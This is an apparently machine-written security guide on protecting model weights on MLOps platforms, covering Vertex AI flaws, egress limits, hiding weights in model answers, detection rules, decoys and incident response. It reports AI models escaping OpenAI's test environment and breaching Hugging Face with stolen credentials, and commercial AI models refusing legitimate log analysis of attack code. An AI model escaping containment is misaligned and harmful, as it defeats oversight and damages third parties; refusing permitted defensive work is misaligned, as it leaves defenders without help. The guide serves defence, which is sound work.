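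The cloud provider may also hold copies of a model. When a customer deploys a model on Vertex AI, Google places its files in a project that Google manages, where the customer's own storage permissions don't apply. Unit 42 has twice found ways to reach such copies.

### A deployed model that could read the others

The second attack in *ModeLeak* starts when someone in an organisation deploys a malicious model, such as one a data scientist found in a public collection. The model's package also contains the attacker's program, and deploying the package starts that program on a serving machine.

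In the researchers' test, the program ran under the account that Google used for serving predictions, which had broad read-only access. The researchers downloaded the container images of models that other teams had deployed in the same project. They then found storage buckets with the files of every deployed model, including the adapters of fine-tuned language models.

Google's console had disabled export for those language models, but the serving account could still copy the adapters directly from storage. An administrator who saw the greyed-out button could reasonably have thought that nobody could download the models. Google has fixed the flaw. Unit 42 recommends letting very few people deploy models in a project that holds sensitive ones, and checking every model before deployment, whatever its source.

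Checking a model's source takes more than checking its name. In a separate study, Unit 42 described how software can fetch a model by name from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, after the original owner has deleted or transferred it. An attacker who takes over the old name can supply a different model. The problem affected Vertex AI, Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry and thousands of open-source projects, so a scientist might get a malicious model by following instructions that were once safe. A team can avoid this by deploying only from its own copies of outside models it has checked.

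### Uploads to a stranger's bucket

An attacker could exploit the later flaw without any mistake by the victim or access to the victim's project. In *Pickle in the Middle*, a study for Unit 42, Hadad (2026) examined the Vertex AI software development kit (SDK) for Python. When a user uploads a model, the SDK first puts the files in a temporary bucket. If the user hadn't named one, the affected versions chose a predictable name and checked whether a bucket with that name existed, but not who owned it.

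Bucket names are unique across all of Google Cloud, so an attacker could create a bucket with the expected name first and receive the victim's model. The attacker had to know the victim's project ID, which is often public. The victim also had to have no default bucket yet in that region, so teams were exposed when they started in a new region.

The attacker had a copy of the weights as soon as the upload finished. In Hadad's test, the attacker could also replace the model during the roughly 2.5 seconds before Google's service read it. When the victim deployed the replacement, it ran the attacker's code, which obtained a token for the serving account. Hadad used this token to read the files of other deployed models, including one complete model with its trained weights.

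Hadad reported the flaw to Google on 5 March 2026. Google added a random part to the bucket name in version 1.144.0 on 31 March and a check of the bucket's owner in version 1.148.0 on 15 April. Hadad confirmed the flaw in versions 1.139.0 and 1.140.0 and recommends updating to 1.148.0 or later and naming a bucket explicitly. Updating doesn't recover a model already uploaded to someone else's bucket, so teams that used an affected version should also check who owns the bucket their models were uploaded to.

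The serving account in this test had the same name as the one in *ModeLeak*, and it could still read other deployments' models more than a year after Google's fix in response to that study. Both fixes in 2026 changed the software kit, and Hadad mentions no change to the account's permissions. Customers should assume that code in one deployed model may be able to read other models deployed in the same project, and should keep their most valuable models in a separate project.

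### How long it takes to copy a model

The time it takes to copy a model depends on its size and the speed of the connection. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 GB, or 112 billion bits. A connection that carries a billion bits per second transfers the model in 112 seconds.

| What the thief copies | Size | Time at 1 Gbit/s | Time at 10 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
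| Adapter with 8.4 million parameters | 17 MB | 0.13 seconds | 13 seconds |
| Model with 7 billion parameters | 14 GB | 112 seconds | 3.1 hours |
| Model with 1 trillion parameters | 2 TB | 4.4 hours | 18.5 days |

The adapter is small because LoRA, the usual method, leaves the model's large tables of numbers unchanged and adds to some of them the product of two much thinner tables. Suppose a 7-billion-parameter model has 32 layers, and the team adapts two 4,096-by-4,096 tables in each. If the thin tables are 16 numbers wide, the adapter has 32 × 2 × 2 × 4,096 × 16 parameters, or about 8.4 million.

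Slowing the connection to 10 Mbit/s gives a security team more than two weeks to notice the theft of the largest model in the table, a few hours for the 7-billion-parameter model, and 13 seconds for the adapter. An egress limit therefore protects large models far better than adapters. This matters most to companies that adapt a public model, because anyone can download the base model and the adapter contains everything the company has added.

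These times assume that the thief copies the weights without compressing them first. Brown and colleagues compressed a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, making it about 14 times smaller, and then repaired it with further training. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. Such heavy compression is impractical for running a model day to day, but a thief can accept a slow, expensive repair. If the method worked equally well on a trillion-parameter model, the copying time would fall from 18.5 days to about 32 hours.

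Compression may not always work equally well. With a 7-billion-parameter model and much less repair training, the score fell from 70.5% to 65.5% at about three bits per parameter and to 48.5% at one and a half. Brown and colleagues also suggest that a 70-billion-parameter model might shrink 160 times, but they based that figure on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals and didn't run full performance tests. In 2024, RAND advised assuming that a thief needs at most four bits per parameter, and preferably planning for a tenth of the model's size or less, which still looks sensible. A tenth of a trillion-parameter model would take about 44 hours to transfer at 10 Mbit/s.

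### What egress limits can do

Egress limits apply however an intruder got in. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB over the network. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had begun to limit the data leaving the systems that hold its weights. It called these controls preliminary and expected the limits to eventually make it very difficult to steal a model before anyone noticed. The company said that setting them up had already improved detection, because it had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why.

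RAND's interviews with 32 experts revealed sharp disagreement about limits on outbound data. Some considered them extremely useful and nearly free of side effects, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to normal use. The experts may have disagreed partly because they had different systems in mind. A low limit hardly affects a machine that only answers questions in text, since it sends out little data, but a research team that moves models between machines all day would notice the limit at once.

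RAND suggested capping the total output for researchers who run their own code next to the weights, for example at 1% of the weights' size per year. That allows 20 GB for the trillion-parameter model, 140 MB for the 7-billion-parameter one, and 168 KB for the adapter. The adapter's limit is about 56 pages of plain text, which is too little for a year's work. RAND warned that the approach might fail if much smaller models became worth protecting.

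A limit on outbound data has to cover every route the data can take. A limit on the company's own network has no effect on a thief who uses a stolen key to download from a cloud bucket to a home computer, because the data never passes through that network. It also doesn't slow a copy from one bucket to another inside the provider's systems. The bucket therefore has to refuse requests from outside the company's network, and the platform's identities must not be able to write to other organisations' buckets.

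The limit on outbound data must also apply to the total across all servers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an intruder who controls 10,000 servers and takes a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. For a 2 TB model, that is 200 MB per server, which takes under three minutes to send at 10 Mbit/s.

If a company blocks all other routes, an intruder on the serving machine can still hide pieces of the weights in the model's answers. Brown and colleagues estimate how long this would take for a model with 1.8 trillion parameters. They divide the model's size in bits by the number of hidden bits that the intruder's accounts can receive each day. They assume that 200,000 accounts each receive ten pages of text a day and that a tenth of the data can be used for hiding. The theft then takes 6,000 days, or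 188 if the intruder compresses the weights by a factor of 32. If each account also receives one image a day, the theft takes about 118 days without compression and less than four with it.

The chance of completing the theft undetected is (1 − p)^T, where p is the daily probability of detection and T is the number of days the theft takes. If p is 0.1%, as Brown and colleagues assume, compression raises the chance for the text-only theft from 0.25% to 83%. If p is 1%, the compressed theft would succeed only about 15% of the time, so better detection can undo much of the benefit of compression. All these inputs are rough assumptions, and 200,000 false accounts are plausible only on a service with many millions of users.

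Rinberg and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, propose a way to detect weights hidden in a model's answers. A separate, trusted machine recalculates each answer using the same random choices and flags those that differ too much. In their tests on a 30-billion-parameter model, less than 0.5% of the traffic could still carry hidden data. They estimate that the check would lengthen the theft of a 1 TB model from about a day to more than 200 days. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests another approach, in which the most capable model gives only very short answers to a weaker model, which writes the full text for the user. Both ideas suit companies that serve a large model to the public. On most MLOps platforms, an intruder doesn't need to hide weights in answers because they can still download them directly.

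### Which intruder each control stops

| Control | Whom it stops | Whom it doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption at rest | Someone who gets hold of a disk or a raw backup | Anyone whose login may read the file |
| Approval of downloads by a second person | A thief with one stolen login | An intruder on a server or job that loads weights automatically |
| Egress limit | A thief in a hurry to copy a large model | A thief who wants an adapter, or who copies slowly and goes unnoticed |
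| Serving without download rights | A thief with the login of someone who only uses the model | An intruder on the serving machine; an imitator |
| Hardware-protected computing | Someone who controls the machine beneath the model's software | Someone who exploits a flaw in that software |
| Deleting old checkpoints | A thief looking for forgotten versions | A thief who wants the current model |

Encryption at rest often protects model weights less than people expect, because the storage service decrypts files for anyone with the right permissions, including a thief using an authorised login. Encryption protects them better if permission to use the decryption key is separate from permission to read the bucket, and only the serving machine and a few people have both.

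Under Anthropic's two-party control, for example, an employee who needs access to weights has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's agreement each time, and the access expires automatically. RAND advised that making a full copy of the weights should also require a senior executive's consent, and that no more than 20 people should be able to make one. This kind of approval works when requests are rare. If scientists download adapters 50 times a day, the second person will soon approve requests without reading them.

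Most users need only a model's answers, so removing their right to download its files affects them little. RAND recommended software that accepts text and returns only text, and described a similar interface for fine-tuning. It warned that the interface must also be hard to misuse, because a function that returns one weight per call can reveal them all through repeated calls. The restriction most affects researchers who study a model's inner workings, because many of their tools need the full weights.

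Confidential computing uses hardware to keep a program's memory encrypted while it runs. The hardware can also prove which software is running, so a key service can release the decryption key only to an approved version. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that the technology was promising, but in mid-2024 they considered it not yet ready for production. Cloud providers have since begun renting out machines with AI chips that support it. It does not protect the weights if the approved software lets a malicious model package run its own program inside the protected area, as in *ModeLeak*, because that program can read them.

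Deleting old checkpoints is the cheapest of these controls and also reduces storage costs. The team should first check that nobody still needs them. Backups and earlier file versions may survive the deletion.

A watermark can help trace a theft but doesn't prevent it. Brown and colleagues took about a tenth of a second to hide a 128-bit code in one layer of a model, recording where and when the owner had made that copy. They could still read the code after further training. They didn't test whether it would survive a thief's attempts to remove it.

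These controls all protect files, but RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that the methods behind a model are spread across code, documents and people's knowledge, so there is no single file to protect. A competitor may be able to learn a good deal about how to build a similar model from the settings and results recorded on an MLOps platform's tracking server.

### Thefts on record

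There appears to be no public, confirmed case of an intruder copying a company's private weights through an MLOps platform. The attacks in the IBM and Unit 42 studies were tests.

Weights have also leaked in other ways. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of the time leaked permanently, citing press reports about Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. LLaMA appeared online after Meta gave it to approved researchers, and Mistral blamed an employee of a customer with early access. In both cases the source seems to have been someone who was allowed to have the files, so requiring a login or updating software would not have prevented the leak.

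Intruders have controlled machines that run AI models. In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) describe attacks on clusters running Ray, a library for spreading computing over many machines. In the campaign they uncovered in November 2025, intruders mined cryptocurrency and searched for AWS credentials. In an earlier campaign they reported in 2024, attackers also took data from running AI workloads. Some of those intruders could probably have copied weights, but that doesn't prove they did.

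Hugging Face suffered an intrusion in July 2026. According to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), the company had seen no evidence that the attacker tampered with public models or datasets. That statement covers only changes to public files, so it doesn't show whether someone copied private ones.

The lack of confirmed cases is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. Copying a model leaves the original in place and working, and many organisations don't log each download, so a theft can go unnoticed. Breach-reporting laws mostly concern personal data, so a company that discovers the theft of its weights may have no duty to announce it.

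### The invented firm's models

The firm's language model and 30 adapters take up about 14.5 GB, less than 1% of the 2 TB in the bucket of model files. The rest is checkpoints and discarded versions. The yearly comparison job needs ten of the old versions, which take up 140 GB, so the administrator moves these to an archive that requires a temporary grant. After asking the five projects whether they need anything else, the administrator deletes the remaining 1.85 TB, including the backups.

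Scientists lose direct access to the bucket. Each project's members can now download only their own six adapters from the tracking server, and they use the language model through the endpoint.

| Route from one scientist's login | Could copy before | Can copy now |
|---|---|---|
| Bucket of model files | 2 TB | Nothing |
| Tracking server | The language model and 30 adapters | Six adapters, about 101 MB |
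| Training job | All 2 TB, through the old shared identity | The 14 GB language model |

A thief could copy the six adapters in 81 seconds at 10 Mbit/s. But the adapters work only with the firm's own language model, so they are of limited use to a thief who can't get that model too.

The training jobs are the weak point because they have to read the language model to produce adapters, so a thief with a scientist's login can submit a job that saves the model as its result. The administrator lets the jobs connect only to the storage and services they need, and caps each job's upload to the tracking server at 50 MB, about three times the size of an adapter. The jobs can no longer write checkpoints to shared storage that scientists can read.

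A thief would now need 280 jobs to copy the 14 GB model in pieces, or 53 after compressing it to three bits per parameter. The 7-billion-parameter model in Brown and colleagues' tests kept most of its score at that level of compression. The limit doesn't block the copying jobs, so the firm still has to notice one scientist submitting an unusual number of them.

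## Detecting reconnaissance and bulk download

At the invented firm, the upload cap means a thief needs about 53 training jobs to copy the language model, even after compressing it. This helps only if the firm records the jobs and someone notices them.

An intruder with a valid login usually starts with reconnaissance, listing the platform's models and datasets and reading their descriptions to choose what to take, and then downloads the files. The platform can record the reconnaissance and the storage service can record the downloads, but the cloud providers' default settings leave gaps in both records.

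### Records that can show a theft

The platform's activity records show who listed, opened or changed models, datasets and jobs. SageMaker's records include the request, its time, who made it and the IP address it came from, according to AWS's *Logging and Monitoring*. Activity records can show that someone looked at a model, but they may not show that anyone copied its files if those are in a separate storage bucket.

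The storage service's read logs show each time someone opens a file, so they are the best evidence of copying. All three large cloud providers leave these logs off by default for files in storage buckets.

Sign-in records can show a login from an unfamiliar country, or a device code sign-in like the one in IBM's Azure attack. They don't show an intruder who uses an API key or a copied token, because that intruder doesn't sign in. *Theoretical Foundation*, Learn in Practice's study guide for Azure, says that keeping sign-in records for more than seven days requires a paid licence.

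Network flow records show which addresses exchanged data and how much, but not what the data was. They could reveal a training job that sends 14 GB to an unfamiliar address. They miss downloads from a cloud bucket to a home computer, as does an egress limit on the organisation's own network. Customers generally have to turn these records on for each cloud network.

A self-run tracking server keeps a web log of the requests it receives. If the server fetches files from storage for its users, the storage records show only the server's identity, so the web log is needed to find out whose computer asked for a file. Hawkins explains that an administrator has to start MLflow with extra settings to get a proper log, and should send it to a central system along with the organisation's other logs. These settings date from 2025 and are for the Gunicorn web server, so a team should check that its version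 of MLflow still uses Gunicorn.

### Default settings at Azure, AWS and Google

| Provider | Recorded by default | Missing until the customer turns it on |
|---|---|---|
| Azure | Creating, changing and starting resources, kept for 90 days | Azure Machine Learning's own detailed logs; reads of stored files; reads of secrets in a vault |
| AWS | Management actions, including listing and describing SageMaker models, kept for 90 days | Reads of files in S3 |
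| Google Cloud | Changes to models, datasets and jobs, and exports of models and datasets | Listing and viewing models and datasets; reads of files in storage buckets |

On AWS, the free event history covers one region at a time, so an investigator has to check each region the organisation uses. AWS's *Enabling CloudTrail event logging for S3 buckets and objects* says that file reads never appear in this history. To record them, the customer has to set up a separate log, and AWS's *WKLD.07* recommends doing so for every bucket with sensitive or business-critical data.

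According to Microsoft's *Monitor Azure Machine Learning*, Azure generates detailed logs automatically but doesn't collect or store them until the customer creates a "diagnostic setting" that determines where they go. Azure Blob Storage needs its own setting (Microsoft's *Monitor Azure Blob Storage*). It logs reads, writes and deletions of files as separate categories, so if a team records only writes to save money, its logs will show when someone replaces a model but not when someone copies one. Each key vault also needs its own logging. Microsoft's incident response team warns that without it, investigators often struggle to tell which secrets an intruder read.

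Microsoft's recommended alerts for Azure Machine Learning cover failed deployments, machines that don't work and use of more than 90% of the computing quota, but none is designed to detect theft.

According to Google Cloud's *Vertex AI audit logging information*, Google logs every model export, and customers can't turn this off. The theft from Vertex AI that Hawkins and Thompson demonstrated would therefore leave at least one record. Listing the models before the export and downloading from the bucket afterward would be logged only if the customer had turned on data access logs.

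Even with these logs on, some downloads may go unrecorded. Google Cloud's *Enable Data Access audit logs* describes a list of accounts whose access Google doesn't log. A project's administrator can't turn off logs that the organisation has turned on, but can add accounts to this list, so the security team should review it regularly. Google also keeps no audit logs for public files (Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview*). An analyst with only the ordinary role for viewing logs can't see data access records in their default location and may wrongly conclude that there are none.

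Google says it leaves these logs off because they can be very large. A training job that reads 10 million small image files ten times produces 100 million read records. AWS charges extra for such records but lets customers filter them or combine them into summaries (AWS's *Logging data events*). A team can therefore record every read of its model files, which are opened much less often, and keep summaries for training data. Excluding training jobs from the logs would save more, but it would also hide an intruder who uses a job to read the data.

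Ninety days of log history may be too short, since the token that exposed 38 TB of Microsoft's data was public for almost three years. Copies of the logs should go to a separate account where the platform's administrators can't delete them, since an intruder may have stolen an administrator's login.

### IBM's detection rules

In the June 2025 study, Hawkins published rules for finding the attacks in logs. The conference slides list six for Azure Machine Learning, covering reconnaissance and the theft and poisoning (harmful alteration) of datasets and models. There are three for SageMaker, covering model theft, model poisoning and changes to a notebook's start-up script. Hawkins says in the slides that the rules came from an attack specialist, not a detection engineer, so it makes sense to treat them as a starting point.

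The SageMaker rule for theft triggers when one identity at one network address lists the models, reads a model's description, checks whether a bucket keeps old versions of its files, and fetches a file, all within 24 hours. An AWS account with default settings doesn't record the last step, so the rule can never produce an alert there. A team could mistake the lack of alerts for evidence that nobody has stolen anything.

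For Azure Machine Learning, Hawkins explains in detail only the rule for detecting poisoning. It combines the platform's records of someone viewing models and datastore links with the storage service's records of someone reading and then writing files. A theft leaves the same records, except for the writes. Hawkins matches the two sets of records by Azure subscription and resource group (a set of resources that a customer manages together). Since many people may work in one group, the team should also check that the matched records come from the same person.

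The MLflow version consists of three searches of the web log, one for the name MLOKit, one for requests that search the list of model versions, and one for requests that fetch files. The team has to combine the results of the last two itself to find a user who did both.

### Why one set of records isn't enough

Data scientists look at models all day, and jobs constantly read files, so neither action is suspicious by itself. The platform's logs might show that someone viewed 30 models, and the storage logs might show that someone downloaded a file from the bucket, perhaps one with a meaningless name. Together, the two logs would show that the same person viewed these models, most of them unrelated to their work, and then downloaded the production model.

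To join the records, a team needs a value that appears in each of them, usually an identity. SageMaker notebooks and jobs appear in the logs under their machine identity, so if 40 people share one identity, one person's search and another's download can look like the work of a single thief. *Audit trail management*, an older AWS guide, suggests creating a separate role for each user. Turning on SageMaker's option to pass on the user's identity also makes the logs identify the person, according to AWS's *Monitoring and auditing with CloudTrail* (2026).

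Joining records doesn't help if the intruder never opens the platform. Microsoft's *Inside the attack chain* (2025) describes attackers who look for Azure storage accounts by guessing their names, sometimes with suggestions from a language model. They can find exposed data and credentials this way without creating a record in Azure Machine Learning. The storage records therefore need their own rules, such as an alert when an identity reads from a bucket for the first time.

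| Rule | What it would miss |
|---|---|
| SageMaker: four steps by one identity at one address in 24 hours | A thief who spreads the steps over several days, changes address or already knows where the files are |
| Azure Machine Learning: views of models and links, combined with file reads | A thief who goes straight to the storage account |
| MLflow: the name MLOKit | A thief who renames the tool or uses a different one |
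| MLflow: model searches and file fetches | A thief with a key to the bucket |

The SageMaker rule also requires the intruder to check the bucket's versions, which a thief using another tool may have no reason to do. A team can drop this condition, but the rule will then match more normal work. Searching for MLOKit's name takes almost no effort and produces few false alarms, so it is worth keeping to catch careless intruders.

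Slow copying is harder to detect. Someone who copies a 14 GB model at half a gigabyte a day needs 28 days and may never exceed a daily limit. If the team also adds up each person's downloads over 30 days and sets an alert at 5 GB, the alert will trigger on the tenth day, when the thief still has 9 GB left to copy.

For the invented firm's training jobs, even a running total may not be enough. Suppose a busy scientist submits five jobs a day, each producing a 17 MB adapter. A thief who also submits five a day and fills each 50 MB upload can copy the compressed language model in 11 working days, but the files are easy to spot because they are three times the normal size. With 17 MB pieces, the thief needs about 155 jobs, or 31 working days, and both the number of jobs and the file sizes look normal. The firm would then have to check the files' contents, for example by testing whether each one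 loads as a working adapter.

### False alarms at the invented firm

The firm's first rule flags anyone who lists the models on the tracking server and downloads one within 24 hours. On a typical working day, 4 of the 40 scientists do this for legitimate work, so the rule produces 1,000 false alarms over a year of 250 working days. If one real theft also occurs that year and the rule catches it, about 1 alert in 1,000 points to a real theft.

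If each alert takes 15 minutes to check, the firm spends 250 hours a year on them, or more than six weeks of one person's time. Analysts will soon start closing these alerts without checking them, probably including the true one.

The firm then narrows the rule so that it produces an alert only if the request comes from a new address, the user tries to open another project's models, or the amount of data is unusual for that user. The server refuses requests for other projects' models but logs them, and a scientist has little reason to make many. A new address is harder to detect because the server is behind the firm's VPN and its log shows only internal addresses. The firm has to look up the user's real address in the VPN's log.

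Suppose these conditions reduce the false alarms to 20 a year but catch only 80% of thefts. The share of alerts that are true is the number of true alerts divided by the number of all alerts:

0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 20) ≈ 1 in 26

Checking these alerts takes about five hours a year, so an analyst has time to call the scientist about each one. However, the firm misses one theft in five. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on whether anyone would have read the other 980 alerts. The firm can still log those matches without alerting anyone, in case it later needs to investigate a particular login.

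The result also depends on how common theft is. If a theft happens once in ten years, only about 1 alert in 250 is true. The firm can count false alarms by running the rule on its old logs, but it can't measure the 80% detection rate that way because it knows of no past thefts. It can only estimate the rate by simulating different kinds of theft.

### Decoys

A decoy is a key, dataset or model that nobody has a reason to use, so almost any use of it is suspicious. The firm could leave an AWS key with no permissions in an old notebook, put an attractively named fake dataset in each bucket, and register a model with random weights. It would then set an alert for any attempt to use the key or open the files.

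Decoys produce far fewer false alarms than rules that flag unusual behaviour. If the firm has one theft a year, half of all thieves touch a decoy, and the decoys cause two false alarms a year, then 1 alert in 5 is real. Decoys can also catch thieves who download slowly, since opening one decoy file is enough to trigger an alert. They work best against intruders who take everything they can find. The attackers in Sysdig's decoy notebooks, for example, took fake AWS keys within minutes.

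A decoy will never catch a thief who knows which model they want. It also won't catch a dishonest employee who knows which files are decoys, so few people should have the list. An alert on listing the registry would go off all day, because every user who lists it sees the decoy's name. Decoys also depend on the same logs as other detection methods, so a decoy dataset in a bucket that doesn't record reads will never cause an alert.

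Backup programs, virus scanners and secret scanners open every file they can, so the firm has to find out which of its own programs open the decoys. Exempting a program's identity from the alerts stops its false alarms, but an intruder who steals that identity can then open the decoys without triggering an alert. An automatic process might also deploy the decoy model or train on the decoy data, so the firm needs to keep both outside any folder that such a process reads.

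### Alerts from the Hugging Face intrusion

Most security teams already have general alerts for cloud accounts. Elastic, which sells software for collecting logs and detecting attacks, compared its detection rules with public accounts of the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face. The intruders were AI models that had escaped from the environment where OpenAI was testing them. They used a malicious dataset to run code on a machine that processed datasets, collected credentials there, and moved through several internal clusters between about 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions and reported that the only customer content they accessed was the solutions to security challenges in five datasets.

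Several of Elastic's rules would also be useful on an MLOps platform:

| Alert | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| A long-term AWS key appears at a new address | Someone copied the key from a notebook or from public code |
| A temporary AWS token appears at several addresses | Someone took the token from a training machine and used it elsewhere |
| An identity asks AWS for the first time which account it belongs to | Someone is testing a stolen key |
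| An account reads many secrets in a Kubernetes cluster within a short time | An intruder controls a notebook or job with broad permissions |
| A program that processes data starts a command shell | A malicious dataset or model is running code |
| A machine contacts an unusual address or a file-sharing site | Data may be leaving |

These alerts mostly cover the theft and use of credentials, and none is specific to a model registry. If an intruder with a scientist's password downloads a model through the normal interface from a familiar address, the alerts probably won't fire. They complement IBM's rules, which target that kind of download but not the theft of the login.

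Elastic has a commercial interest in showing that its product covers the attack, though it says it doesn't claim complete coverage. It worked from public reports and demonstrated part of the product on invented data, so its comparison shows which behaviour the rules are meant to detect, but not that they would have detected these intruders in time. Other products can use the same records, and a team can write similar rules for the software it already has.

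Elastic also advises against trusting everything an approved program does. The malicious code at Hugging Face ran with the normal identity of a machine that was supposed to process datasets. Alerts about credentials or unusual connections should therefore stay on even for approved programs.

An intruder that acts this quickly can also produce thousands of alerts. According to Elastic, Hugging Face first noticed the campaign when a language model sorting its security records connected signals that separate rules might not have linked. A smaller team can get some of the same benefit by grouping all alerts about one identity or machine, so an analyst sees one case instead of 200 alerts.

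### Replaying the authorised test

To check whether its alerts work, the invented firm repeats the authorised test with the fictitious data scientist's account. For each action, it measures the time until the first alert and then the time until a person responds, for example by disabling the login. Marking the alert as "seen" doesn't count as a response.

The tester varies the method. One attempt uses MLOKit and another a different program, so that the search for the tool's name can't account for every success. Some attempts take place at night or at the weekend. The firm gets these results (the figures are invented):

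| Tester's action | Time to alert | Time from alert to action |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the decoy model on a Tuesday morning | 6 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Downloads six adapters from a new address on a Tuesday morning | 41 minutes | 55 minutes |
| Does the same on a Saturday night | 41 minutes | 33 hours |
| Submits five jobs a day with 50 MB of output each | 2 days | 2 hours |
| Opens 500 raw data files under a temporary grant | No alert | No action |

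The adapters take 81 seconds to copy at 10 Mbit/s, so no realistic alert would have come in time to stop the theft. An alert can still prevent the thief from using the login for anything else. The 41 minutes include an average wait of 30 minutes for a rule that runs only once an hour. Running it every five minutes would cut that wait to two and a half minutes. For the jobs, two days is fast enough, since the thief would have needed 11 working days to copy the whole model.

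On Saturday the alert went to a mailbox that nobody reads at weekends. An alert at Hugging Face similarly failed to page anyone. The firm now sends alerts about decoys and new addresses to the phone of whoever is on duty.

Reads of the raw data triggered no alert because the firm, to save money, had logged reads only for the bucket of model files. It now logs reads of the raw data by people, who rarely open it since the firm moved to temporary access grants. For the preparation job, it keeps daily summaries. The tester then opens another 500 files to check that the alert arrives.

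## Responding when credentials or files have been taken

When an alert turns out to be real, the team has to stop the intruder, find out what they took and tell the people affected. The order matters because doing one of these badly can undermine the others. Deleting an infected machine stops the intruder's program but also destroys the evidence on it, and putting a new key on a machine the intruder still controls gives them that key too. Two sets of events in 2026 help to establish the right order.

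### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing got into Hugging Face by running code from a malicious dataset. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder used stolen credentials to move through several internal clusters over a weekend.

On 27 July Hugging Face published a technical account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). According to its summary, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes at length, the intruder read five customer datasets and some records of search queries but affected no public models. The intruder spent roughly two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems, according to trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants*, an analysis that AI models drafted and a person reviewed. Most of the about 17,600 actions recovered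 from 9 to 13 July failed, according to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026), so the total exaggerates the damage.

Hugging Face's security software connected the suspicious signals but didn't rate the result as urgent, so it paged nobody. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the busiest day was Saturday 11 July, with 7,677 actions, or 44% of the total. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

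The company fixed the two weaknesses that had let the code run, removed the intruder and rebuilt the compromised machines. It revoked and replaced the credentials it knew were affected, then began replacing others as a precaution. It also blocked its containers from reaching the metadata service, brought in outside investigators and informed the police.

### The October breaches and the resale of model access

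AI developer platforms are hosted services where customers run models or programs that use models. Customers often store their keys there as environment variables. In *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms*, an analysis for Wiz, Read and McCarthy (2026) counted at least nine such platforms that disclosed incidents in October 2026. In every public account, the intruders were looking for stored environment variables, especially those that gave access to AI models.

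| Platform | Date in October | Cause given by the company | Known consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks AI | 6 | Intruders obtained credentials | Theft of secrets, account details and billing data |
| Zeabur | 14 | Intruders obtained credentials | The company is closing because of the incident |
| Lightning AI | 15 | Intruders obtained credentials | Wiz reports none |
| OpenCode | 16–17 | An old system | Customers reported bills of hundreds to thousands of dollars |
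| Railway | 20 | Excessive access gained in its build systems | Alleged theft of about $371,000 in cryptocurrency |
| Warp | 23 | An outside supplier | Exposure of AI agents' logs and usage data |
| Northflank | 30 | None given | Customers reported misuse of their AI keys |

The other two were Andromeda and CommandCode. Wiz soon added Nvidia's Brev, Trigger.dev and Chainstack, and *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) added WorkOS. The customers' losses in the table come from social media posts, so they are a poor guide to the total.

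Lightning AI had already suffered a supply-chain attack, in which someone tampers with software that others install. Read and McCarthy don't say whether that attack led to the October incident. They also found no single flaw or supplier that connected the platforms. Fireworks, OpenCode and Warp reported signs of a swarm of AI agents. Investigators working for Fireworks later blamed its first breach on a well-known criminal group that wanted money (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). Criminals can use AI agents, so both accounts may be true, but nobody has shown that one group attacked all the platforms.

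Security companies call the theft and resale of access to AI models "LLMjacking". Read and McCarthy think brokers, who handle the resale, encourage more thefts by giving thieves an easy way to sell what they steal. Some demand may come from people who want to train a competing model on the model's answers, a method called distillation. OpenCode and CommandCode blamed their incidents on such attempts.

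Wiz traced how two companies' keys were misused after being stolen from a breached platform. Within 30 minutes of the theft, someone using a home internet address tried both keys during a one-minute sweep that tested keys from several organisations. For the next few days, each key was used for only 14 to 120 calls a day, apparently to check that it still worked.

Four days after the first test of one stolen key, the thief checked which models it gave access to. A few hours later they looked up its usage limits, and 22 seconds after that they began using it in bulk. They made about 800,000 calls in thirty hours, or seven a second, and about 90% succeeded. At a hypothetical price of five cents per successful call, the owner's bill would be $36,000. The calls stopped when someone dealt with the key.

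The owner could have avoided nearly all of this cost by revoking the key during those four days. An alert on spending would probably not have helped, because 120 calls a day are hard to notice on a busy key. But both keys had previously been used heavily from the breached platform's own addresses, so an alert for a new address could have caught the first test. The key's permissions let the thief spread calls over data centres around the world, and usage limits blocked only about 6% of the calls. A key restricted to one region would probably have hit those limits sooner.

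Read and McCarthy chose these two cases as examples, so the four-day delay may not be typical. A team should plan for a thief who starts using a key in bulk on the first day.

### Saving the records and cutting off the intruder

The team should first save the evidence, which need not delay the rest of the response by more than a few minutes. One person copies the logs to a separate account and stops any automatic deletion while another blocks the affected machine's network connections. The machine should stay switched on but isolated until someone has copied its disk and, if possible, its memory. Training machines need particular care because the platform usually deletes them, along with any logs stored on them, when the job ends. The team should also record what it does and when, or it may later mistake its own actions for the intruder's.

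While stopping the attack, Hugging Face managed to retrieve some of the logs from an outside machine that the intruder had used as a base. These logs gave the company part of its evidence, but it was lucky to get them, and few victims can expect to find such records.

Thousands of actions are too many to read by hand, so Hugging Face tried to analyse them with commercial AI models, but these refused much of the work because it involved real attack code. The company then used GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on its own machines and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face advises others to choose and test such a model before they need it.

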